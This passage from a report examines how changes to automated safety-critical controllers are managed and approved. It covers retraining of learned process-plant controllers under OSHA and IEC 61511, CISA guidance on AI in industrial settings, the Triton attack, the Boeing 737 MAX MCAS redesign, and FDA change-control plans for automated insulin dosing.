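Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years, a sensor once in 250 years and the logic solver once in 1,000 years. With yearly tests, their probabilities of failure are 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.05%. Any one failure defeats the trip, so the total is about 0.75%, which meets level 2. If the trip can be tested only during a shutdown and the owner runs the plant for two years between shutdowns, the total doubles to 1.5%. The trip then meets only level 1, although nobody has altered any equipment.

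The US version of the standard therefore requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve changes" to the safety system, except for replacements in kind (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*). In practice, engineers must analyse how a change would affect safety and get authorisation before making it, then test the result and update the documents.

Retraining the controller does not modify the safety system, so these rules do not apply to it directly. But the safety system's required level depends on assumptions about the process, including how often the system will have to act, and a new policy can change that. Under the standard, owners should compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed. This comparison could reveal a problem with a new policy, but only after the policy has run for some time.

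### Management of change, step by step

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has the current text under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable gas such as butadiene. It exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks that need no cooling, so it would probably not cover a petrol depot like Buncefield. It does not apply in Japan or Saudi Arabia.

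Paragraph (l) requires employers to manage changes through written procedures. These must cover the chemicals in a process, its technology and equipment, the instructions for running it, and any alteration to buildings or containers that affects it. Staff at Yokkaichi would like to hold the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%, and a similar plan at an American plant shows how the procedure works. Suppose engineers there increase the weight on level errors in the reward function and retrain the policy. Before they install it, the procedure must address five matters:

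1. The technical basis for the change. The engineers would explain why a steadier level is worth having, and attach the old and new rewards with the simulator results for both policies.

2. Its impact on safety and health. A policy that holds the level more tightly may have to move the valves further or more often. The steam flow could then vary more, and the team should check whether this brings any other measurement closer to a trip.

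3. Changes to operating procedures, such as when operators should stop the policy. A level 4% from its target used to be normal but would now be a sign of trouble.

4. The time period. A 35-day trial is a temporary change, so it needs an end date and a plan for returning to the old policy.

5. Authorisation. The rule requires the employer to specify what approval is necessary, but doesn't name a post or require an outside reviewer.

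The employer must inform and train everyone whose job the change affects before the process restarts. At Yokkaichi, this training could have included simulator recordings of the valve movements that later worried the operators.

The employer must update the operating procedures and the process safety information if the change affects them. Process safety information is the plant's written technical record, including its safe limits and interlocks. If a plant modification is significant enough to require a change in this record, the employer must also hold a safety review before startup.

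OSHA (1992) expected employers to include diagrams, flow charts and written descriptions of control and interlock systems in this record. If the description of a learned controller includes its reward function, changing a reward weight requires an update to the record and therefore probably a review before startup. An employer who writes only that "an AI system controls the level" could make the same change without updating the record, and so avoid the review.

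The procedure may also apply to changes in the staff around the controller. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), by OSHA's enforcement director at the time, addresses changes in organisation and staffing that could affect a covered process. For example, a plant that cuts its night shift because the policy now adjusts the valves has also changed its fallback.

### Is a retrained policy a "replacement in kind"?

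The rule defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", and exempts it from management of change. If a pump fails and a crew installs another of the same model, nobody needs to analyse the hazards again. OSHA (1996) explained that even an insignificant modification needs management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. By the same standard, changing a reward weight from 1.0 to 1.1 would not be exempt just because the change is small.

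How safe it is to exempt replacements in kind from review depends on how complete the specification is. If the specification for the tank's valve lists only the pipe size, the flow and the ability to shut on command, the slow 40 s valve meets it and counts as a replacement in kind. If it also lists a closing time of 20 s, the new valve needs a review.

One can reasonably argue that a retrained policy should be exempt from management of change. The rule treats controls as process equipment, and a new policy might have the same inputs and command limits as the old one and pass the same tests. If the trips, like the guards that Wan and colleagues describe, work for any controller, then changing the policy may not affect safety.

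But two policies can pass the same tests without being equivalent. A manufacturer can test the few important properties of a replacement pump, such as its flow and pressure, but no one can test the command a policy chooses in every state the plant can reach. Two policies might hold the level equally well in ordinary weather but respond very differently to a blocked pipe. At Fadhili, replacing one agent also changes the conditions that the others face, so testing the new agent alone would not be enough.

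A new reward weight is easier to classify. The reward function belongs in the controller's design specification, so changing it changes what a replacement must satisfy. OSHA (2006) describes the original design and its intent as part of the basis for process changes in the chemical industry, and a new objective very likely changes the controller's intent. The edit affects the plant only once someone installs a policy trained with it, so approval has to come before installation.

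On this reading, which is an interpretation of the wording and not an OSHA ruling, the exemption would apply as follows.

| Change | Exempt as a replacement in kind? |
|---|---|
| Same policy file on a new computer of the same specification | Yes |
| Return to an earlier approved policy | Only if the plant and its limits have not changed since |
| Same reward, retrained on new data | No, unless the specification covers everything the safety analysis relied on |
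| New reward weight | No |
| Wider range of valve commands | No |
| New trip setting | No, and IEC 61511 also applies |

The second row matters at Yokkaichi, where one of the plant's staff said they could go straight back to the current model if the new one they were building did not work. That is a good fallback for a failed trial, provided nobody has modified the column in the meantime.

Yokogawa's accounts show how easily versions become confused. The 2023 announcement reports that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. The later case study says that a new version with higher stability began operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both may be true, for instance if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. But neither account identifies the versions, which a one-line entry in a change record would have done.

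Even if the old model did keep working, that would not show that the modifications needed no review, because they might have affected a situation the policy had not yet encountered. The tank also filled and emptied normally with its slower valve.

Treating every retraining as a full change would take a lot of work. The controllers in the building trials retrained every day, so a three-month trial would have needed about 90 approvals. Medical regulators approve a defined range of software changes in advance, which could be a solution for plants too. Until the process industries have something similar, a plant could train new policies at any time but install them only at fixed intervals, with one review before each installation.

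### What nine agencies recommended in December 2025

In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies suggest passing the recommendations of passive AI systems, which only give advice, through a plant's existing change management process. They also want owners to update AI models regularly and validate them, but they do not say whether an updated model counts as a change or who should approve it.

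The agencies urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. NSA (2025) summarizes the guidance more narrowly, mentioning a human in the loop only for critical decisions.

It is unclear whether Yokkaichi would satisfy either version. Operators watch the column and can stop the policy, but they do not approve each valve movement. Requiring approval would mean going back to the six-month review stage, with an operator entering the settings by hand. Supervision is probably enough for a slow process with independent trips, as long as operators have time to notice a problem and still know how to run the column.

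The second condition becomes harder to meet over time. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust these valves by hand about every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, some may hardly have adjusted them, and a newly hired operator may never have done so. Regular periods of manual control would keep the fallback usable, and the plant could record how well the operators perform.

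Two other recommendations correspond closely to parts of a safety envelope. The agencies want owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as minimum levels of performance and safety for the AI's output. They also want owners to define a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to do maintenance or restore the system from a backup. For a learned controller, the backup should include the reward function, simulator version and command limits as well as the policy file, because restoring an old policy under new limits creates a combination that nobody has tested.

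The agencies also ask owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They want logs to identify the AI separately from any human or other machine user, because otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether an operator or the AI had opened a valve. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such plants.

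The agencies expect that, as owners gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This could catch faults that a simple limit misses. But an anomaly detector often learns what is normal from recent data, so it may come to treat a slow drift towards danger as normal. Retraining the detector also changes the safeguard. It would be safer to add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limits.

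The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for reverting to ordinary control, no minimum time on the fallback, and no conditions for switching the AI back on. This is partly unavoidable, since it covers dams, power grids and chemical plants. It also has no approval route for retraining, which is harder to excuse, because a rule that a named person must approve each new model would work in any of these settings. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it does not override existing legal duties, so a US chemical plant would still have to decide for itself how paragraph (l) applies, or ask OSHA for an interpretation.

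### Triton and the right to change safety logic

These arrangements all assume that the safety system still contains the program its engineers approved. In 2017, attackers hacked into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to alter the software in its safety controllers. The controllers detected an error and shut down part of the plant, and investigators then found the malware, now known as Triton.

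The plant had a separate safety system, as IEC 61511 intends, but the attackers had reached a computer that could reprogram it. Its controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Separate sensors and processors protect against independent faults, but much less against someone who has permission to change both systems.

A successful alteration might have gone unnoticed for a long time, because a safety system that can no longer trip looks the same from the control room as one that has no reason to trip. Engineers can check for altered logic by regularly comparing the running program with the approved copy, which they should store where the plant's ordinary computers cannot change it. They also need to test that the trips work.

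Learned controllers make this protection more important because they add new connections and new users. The policy's computer must read measurements and send commands, and its vendor may want remote access to update it. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. This can work for an AI that only gives advice, but a policy that moves valves must be able to send commands into the network. The connection it uses should reach only the ordinary control system, and the safety controllers should accept no commands or program changes from it.

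The training material needs protection too. The agencies describe logic diagrams and safety-related information as highly valuable to attackers, and a realistic plant simulator may contain much of both. Someone who stole the simulator could study in private how the process approaches its limits and when the trips respond.

The most practical safeguard is to divide the right to make changes. Engineers who edit the reward function or install a new policy should not have accounts that can alter the trips. A change to the safety logic should require approval from someone outside the team that runs the controller, and a second person to turn the key at the cabinet. The key should be returned to the locked position as soon as the work is done, and an alarm should stay on in the control room while it is in any other position.

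## The Boeing 737 MAX: a limit widened without a new safety analysis

MCAS, the flight software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, was a conventional control law that used no machine learning. Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail to about four times its earlier value, but the written safety analysis still described the earlier version. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

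### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. FAA (2020) explains that in a few unusual situations, such as an approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to restore the required feel. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail, to push the nose down.

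Pilots also turn the stabiliser themselves, using electric switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. This is called trimming. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, the elevator may be unable to compensate.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the original logic of MCAS. The system worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, and it read only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Pilots could also cut off electric trim and move the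 stabiliser with a hand wheel.

In both accidents the left sensor gave a false high reading, about 20° above the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59° above it on the Ethiopian flight. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

### Lower speeds, larger movements and repeated activation

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions airliners rarely meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds.

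The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension. Boeing's failure analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

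Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the analysis. This has some logic, because a given stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed. But if MCAS pushes an aircraft into a dive at low speed, the aircraft accelerates, and the same stabiliser position becomes more dangerous.

The redesign also raised the largest movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that two senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether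 the pilot knew about it.

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation, but never tested this under realistic conditions. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, including alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude, and a control column that vibrates to warn of a stall. Both accident crews faced all of these effects.

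It is less clear when repeated activation was introduced. The House Transportation Committee lists it as a difference from the version of MCAS on the KC-46 Air Force tanker, which moved the stabiliser only once per activation and used at least two sensors. The inquiries do not identify a separate decision to allow repeated activation on the 737. The JATR found that Boeing considered several false activations no worse than one, assuming that the crew would retrim the aircraft after each.

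In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS was working against his trimming at low speed. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think it was, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

### Which assumptions depended on 0.6 degrees?

In a change-impact analysis, engineers start with the item being changed and look for every safety claim that relied on its old value. For the tank's replaced valve, this would have led to the trip setting. The JATR gives enough figures to do part of the analysis for MCAS. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and the pilots' switches moved it at 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps retracted.

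| | Limit of 0.6° | Limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a full activation | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 4 s | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 10 s | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time the pilot needs to trim back a full activation | 3 s | 12.5 s |

With the old limit, a false activation ended before the pilot was expected to respond, so the stabiliser moved the same distance whether the pilot took four seconds or ten. The new limit made the movement depend on the pilot's reaction time. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move only slightly more than one degree.

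The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The JATR found no studies to support it. It cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA. The test took place more than three years before the redesign, so the change process cannot explain the whole failure. But a review of the assumptions affected by the larger movement should have started with this test.

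The assumption about repeated activations also depended on the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Suppose a pilot trims back for five seconds after each activation, moving the stabiliser one degree. This more than cancels a movement of 0.6 degrees. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time, every cycle leaves it another 1.5 degrees out of position, or 4.5 degrees after three cycles. Several activations are then much worse than one, unless the pilot trims for long enough each time.

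The flight tests were a third dependency. Boeing had shown that the aircraft was controllable with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees out of trim, which is how far it moves in three seconds at the speed of the pilots' switches. This happened to equal one full activation under the old limit, but was only about a quarter of one under the new limit.

The JATR gives several reasons why Boeing's process could miss such connections. Boeing recorded assumptions in internal coordination sheets, separately from its main requirements database, so engineers who edited a requirement could not easily see which assumptions relied on it. The US rule for modified aircraft required Boeing to assess changed areas and the areas they affected, but not every interaction across the aircraft.

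Boeing had also tried to save work by analysing the worst case, which for the angle-of-attack sensors was the loss of one while the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor dangerous too, and that is much more likely than the double failure, which can be rare enough to accept.

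JATR members recommended that manufacturers check every design change against the original assumptions. They also wanted the FAA to receive a list of all proposed changes, "no matter how trivial", with a description of the other systems each connects to. As with management of change in chemical plants, this process works poorly if the engineers who know the assumptions never see the change.

### Boeing's account and the differences between inquiries

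According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change. Boeing kept the hazard's classification as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The JATR, however, found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Both accounts can be true if nobody added the simulator results to the formal analysis.

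The inquiries also differ on what the FAA knew. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed it during flight tests. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The inspector general also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents covering the change.

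Boeing may therefore be right that it told the FAA, but the information did not reach everyone whose decisions depended on it. A change record that listed the required reviewers would probably have shown that some of them had not been told.

Boeing also told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and had decided that crews could manage them with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and the NTSB found those assumptions consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

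According to HSToday's summary, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. One of these limitations, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, was that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing had not listed MCAS as one.

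Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a small change. In 2013, its employees agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the meeting minutes, calling it a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". A manufacturer should not decide alone how thoroughly the regulator reviews its changes.

### Did the sensor or the training matter more?

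Reliance on a single sensor arguably mattered more than the change process. If MCAS had compared both sensors, it would not have activated in either accident, however far it could move the stabiliser. In December 2015, before Boeing approved the larger movement, one of its engineers asked whether the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failure.

Boeing relied on one sensor because it had not rated a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second. A new analysis that combined the larger movement with slower pilot responses might have raised that rating, which would have required a design that could tolerate a sensor failure. The reliance on one sensor was probably the most important flaw, and a proper review of the change was one of the last good opportunities to fix it.

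The best evidence that training mattered comes from the flight before the Lion Air accident. The same aircraft had the same fault, but a different crew cut off the electric trim and completed the flight by hand. The captain did this only after MCAS had activated several times, and he briefly switched the trim on again. Pilots who knew about MCAS could have recognised the problem sooner.

The Ethiopian flight shows the limits of training. After the first crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms and an instruction to cut off the electric trim. Flight data indicate that the Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Electric trim later came back on, and another automatic nose-down movement followed shortly before the crash. Better training might still have saved one or both flights, but the design left little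 room for a late or incomplete response.

### The repaired design as a specification

The FAA published the repaired design in November 2020. Each part of it corresponds to something the original specification lacked or defined badly.

| Item | Original design | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor assumption | MCAS trusts one sensor | MCAS rejects the readings if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5° |
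| Repeated activation | Possible 5 s after the pilot trims, if the reading stays high | One activation per event, and no other until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Authority | A further movement each time, regardless of the stabiliser's position | No further movement beyond a reference position |
| Fallback | The pilot must trim or cut off the system in time | The pilot can control the aircraft with the column alone |

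When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong, so MCAS stops using both. That is acceptable because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS. The JATR reports that Boeing flew tight turns up to about 2 g without the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, and found no unsafe behaviour. Comparing the two sensors would not detect an error they share.

The old limit of 0.6 degrees applied to each activation, so repeated activations could add up to any total. The new cap on authority applies to the stabiliser's position and leaves the elevator enough control for the pilot to manoeuvre. In the terms used earlier, Boeing defined the new cap by the recoverable set, with the pilot's column as the fallback.

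This time the FAA kept all the approvals for the MCAS change to itself and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The review found problems well beyond MCAS, including a very unlikely flight-computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops erroneous commands. It also had to separate wires that ran too close together.

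The fixes to the MAX also covered maintenance. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed. The sensor's repair manual now requires an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before returning it to service.

### Reporting design changes since the accidents

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. They must also report later design changes that materially alter what they submitted. These duties apply even where the FAA has delegated approvals to the manufacturer. Under the Act, Boeing would have had to report the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

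DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, noted in a letter to the inspector general that the Act also gave the FAA more ways to penalise a manufacturer whose aircraft do not match the approved design. But a duty to report a change does not ensure that anyone works out its effects. The FAA still needs engineers who can identify the assumptions a change affects, and evidence to judge whether those assumptions are realistic.

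That evidence was still incomplete several years after the crashes. HSToday reports that the inspector general's third review, in 2023, found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors such as pilot reactions. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee also alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests for the repaired aircraft, which measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

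## Insulin dosing systems and changes approved in advance

Since the 737 MAX accidents, US aircraft manufacturers have had to report important design changes to their regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them, and it has done so for several automated insulin systems. A dosing error in such a system can kill, and if the automation fails, the user has to take over, perhaps in the middle of the night.

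### From glucose reading to dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, which can cause confusion, seizures or death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

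In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Many systems repeat this every five minutes. The pump delivers a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses). Users still enter or confirm the doses for their meals, so engineers call these systems hybrid closed loops.

CamAPS FX, an Android app by CamDiab, is a well-documented example. The FDA cleared it in May 2024 for people aged two and over, according to the agency's decision summary (hosted by the medical-software company Innolitics). Its algorithm uses adaptive model-predictive control, which means it simulates how glucose would respond to different doses and adjusts its model to the user.

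### Limits on insulin that is still acting

A pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, which keeps acting for hours. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the pump normally delivers one unit an hour to balance the glucose the liver releases. If the person's glucose is 120 mg/dL and their body contains three units more than it needs, the excess would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. Stopping the pump for an hour withholds one unit and offsets only 50 mg/dL of that drop, so glucose is still heading for 20 mg/dL, a medical emergency.

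The reading of 120 was normal, but the person had already left the set of states from which stopping the pump would be enough. Only sugar or emergency treatment could help. The DBLG2 app from the French company Diabeloop makes the user part of the fallback in this situation. If the app predicts low glucose even with the basal rate at zero, it asks the user to eat a calculated amount of carbohydrate, according to the company's description in FDA clearance documents (2025).

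A dose limit must count insulin that is still acting. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the amount delivered, on how fast delivery changes, and on the total over time, including the part "the body has not yet responded to". The guidance covers any device that automatically adjusts treatment based on a measurement of the patient, such as a ventilator that responds to blood oxygen.

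CamAPS FX stops automatic dosing if the user exceeds a set total daily dose. The summary does not give that limit, but it would have to depend on the person. Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm works for people who use between 8 and 250 units a day, and a limit of 250 units would not protect a child who needs 10.

Medtronic has a separate algorithm that only suspends insulin. According to clearance documents from the FDA (2026), it stops the pump when glucose reaches a low limit, which can be set between 50 and 90 mg/dL, or when it predicts that glucose will reach that limit within 30 minutes. A suspension lasts at least 30 minutes unless the user ends it, and at most two hours. The maximum matters because a person without insulin can develop ketoacidosis.

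### Lost signals, false readings and blocked tubes

CamAPS FX stops automatic dosing if it receives no sensor data, if it loses contact with the pump, or if the pump has suspended delivery. Software can easily detect these faults, but a sensor reading that is wrong yet plausible is harder to detect.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when the true value is 110, which is also the target. An algorithm correcting the whole difference would give 70/50 = 1.4 units, and glucose would fall to 40 mg/dL. US regulations require insulin dosing controllers to keep operating safely when they receive data outside specified bounds, but 180 is within any reasonable bounds. A limit on automatic doses would reduce the harm, and so would a finger-prick test, if something prompts the user to do one.

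If the tube is blocked, no insulin reaches the body and glucose rises. The algorithm then increases the dose, and the pump may keep reporting normal delivery. The FDA guidance recommends warning the user when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without having the intended effect. The CamAPS FX summary does not mention this trigger, although US regulations require such controllers to record blockages that the pump reports.

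The guidance also warns that automation can hide a patient's deterioration, just as a good controller in a chemical plant can hide a leaking valve. For example, an infection may raise a person's need for insulin over several days. If the algorithm increases the dose to match, glucose stays normal and no alarm sounds, so the device should also show how much insulin it is delivering.

### The preset basal rate as a fallback

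When CamAPS FX cannot dose automatically, the pump returns to a preset basal rate after about 30 minutes. It also does this within 30 minutes if the phone loses power. A phone without power cannot send a command, so the pump must act as a watchdog and make the change itself when new instructions stop arriving.

If the last command stays in force until the watchdog acts, the extra insulin is

(last commanded rate − preset rate) × time until fallback.

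If the last command is 3 units an hour, the preset rate is 1 unit an hour and the delay is half an hour, the person receives one extra unit of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in the earlier example. Raising the maximum rate or lengthening the delay therefore changes the safety envelope.

An insulin pump has no setting that is safe indefinitely, unlike a tank, which is safe once its inlet shuts. Stopping the pump leads to high glucose, and the preset rate supplies insulin even if glucose is already low. The preset rate is still a reasonable fallback, since people used pumps this way before automation. Medtronic's suspension algorithm adds protection because it works in manual mode.

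This fallback depends on a user who notices the alert and knows what to do. CamDiab therefore advises people who cannot notice alarms or follow the instructions not to use its app. Under the FDA guidance, manufacturers should consider how quickly users react and verify that users can perform the tasks a fallback requires. CamDiab tested the final design in simulated use with 50 representative participants, including children with their caregivers. This tests the user's role directly, but it is weaker evidence than how users respond to real alarms at night.

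### Entering and leaving automatic mode

In the guidance, entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts automatic treatment, and exit criteria are the information it gives the user when automatic treatment ends. For an insulin system, the entrance criteria would include a working sensor and a record of recent doses. When the device leaves automatic mode, it should display the reason and the amount of insulin it has given. It should not hinder a user who wants to take over.

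Returning to automatic mode can also be dangerous. Suppose the sensor fails and the user injects 4 units with a pen. An hour later the sensor recovers and reads 250 mg/dL. If the algorithm does not account for the injection, it may give another 3 units, although the first 4 alone could lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. The guidance recommends that the device prompt the user to report any treatment given in the meantime before automatic dosing resumes.

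In CamAPS FX, automatic mode stays selected until the user turns it off, and after a fault the app keeps trying to re-enter it until the fault clears. Otherwise, a short loss of Bluetooth would leave someone without automation all night. But because no one has to restart the system after each fault, a complete dose record is more important.

Most of these recommendations are not binding, but the regulation for insulin controllers requires measures that keep treatment safe when communication fails or returns, and a log of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.

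The guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to describe a learned algorithm's model, training process and data, but does not name the objective or reward function. A manufacturer could reasonably treat the objective as part of the training process, but an explicit request would be better.

### Predetermined change control plans

Most insulin controllers reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer normally needs another 510(k) for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

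One exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its submission and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the 2024 guidance differed little from the draft, though it broadened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

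A plan has three parts. To illustrate them, suppose a company sells an insulin algorithm that uses a neural network to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, and wants to retrain the network every year.

1. The description of modifications states what will change. The company would retrain the network on new data from users with the same type of diabetes and in the same age range. The network's inputs, the glucose target, the dose limits and the rule that turns predictions into doses would stay the same.

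2. The modification protocol states how the company will develop, test and release each new version. It might require test data from people whose records played no part in training, and a prediction error no larger than that of the cleared version. It might also require that simulated users spend no more time below 70 mg/dL. If a version fails, the company may not release it under the plan.

3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks. For example, a network with a smaller average error might still predict worse during exercise, so the protocol should test exercise separately.

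The FDA could plausibly approve this plan, because it fixes both the change and the test in advance. Now suppose the company also wants to change how the algorithm weighs high glucose against low glucose. The algorithm chooses the settings that minimise

hours above 180 mg/dL + *k* × hours below 70 mg/dL.

A more aggressive setting would reduce time above 180 by 2 hours a day and increase time below 70 by 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. With *k* = 20, the extra time below 70 adds 3 penalty points and the reduced time above 180 removes 2, so the algorithm rejects the setting. With *k* = 10, the extra time below 70 adds only 1.5 points, so the algorithm accepts it. Halving *k* changes the treatment even though the network and all the dose limits stay the same.

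The retraining plan would not cover this change. Because the change could significantly affect safety, the company would very likely need a new 510(k). In principle, a plan could allow a narrow range for *k* if clinical evidence supported both ends. The plan would then have to list the objective as something the company may change, and the company could not treat a new weight as ordinary retraining.

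Manufacturers must keep their own change control even when the FDA has approved changes in advance. In its 2026 letter to Medtronic, the FDA pointed out that the company must review, approve and document design changes even when the agency does not need to see them. In effect, the manufacturer approves each change made under a plan the FDA has already approved. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and selling the changed device without one would break the law.

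Companies that retrain process controllers could use the same three parts. The building trials could then have retrained daily under one approved plan, with an automatic test each day, instead of needing about 90 separate approvals.

### What clinical tests can detect

A modification protocol is only as good as its tests, and a test of average glucose may reveal little about rare emergencies. In seven studies that compared CamAPS FX with other treatments, its users spent 9 to 24 percentage points more of their time in the target glucose range. But they had 16 episodes of severe low glucose, compared with 11 on the other treatments, and five cases of ketoacidosis, compared with one. About 360 people used CamAPS FX, and about 360 used the other treatments.

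The FDA noted that the studies were too small to compare such events, so these numbers do not show that the app is more dangerous. The agency decided to order a further study after the app went on sale. A company would have the same difficulty comparing such events between an old version and an update. Suppose the new version doubled severe episodes from three to six per 100 users a year. In a year-long trial with 100 users on each version, the expected counts would be three and six, and chance could easily produce that difference.

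CamDiab analysed records of ordinary use from 9,869 users to support settings that its trials had not covered, such as long periods in Boost mode. Between 9 and 13 hours of use, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.0% to around 1%, with no reported increase in severe episodes. Such data are a much better reason to accept wider limits than an operator's growing comfort with the system. But users chose when to turn Boost on, so those most at risk may have avoided it.

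The studies used either version 0.3.71 of the algorithm, which CamDiab intended to sell, or version 0.3.46, which the FDA summary describes as functionally identical. Without a record of the versions used, nobody could tell which clinical results applied to the product.

### Authorised plans for insulin systems

The FDA has authorised plans for at least four insulin systems.

| System | Clearance that included the plan | Changes described |
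|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | May 2024 | New pumps and sensors that meet set specifications |
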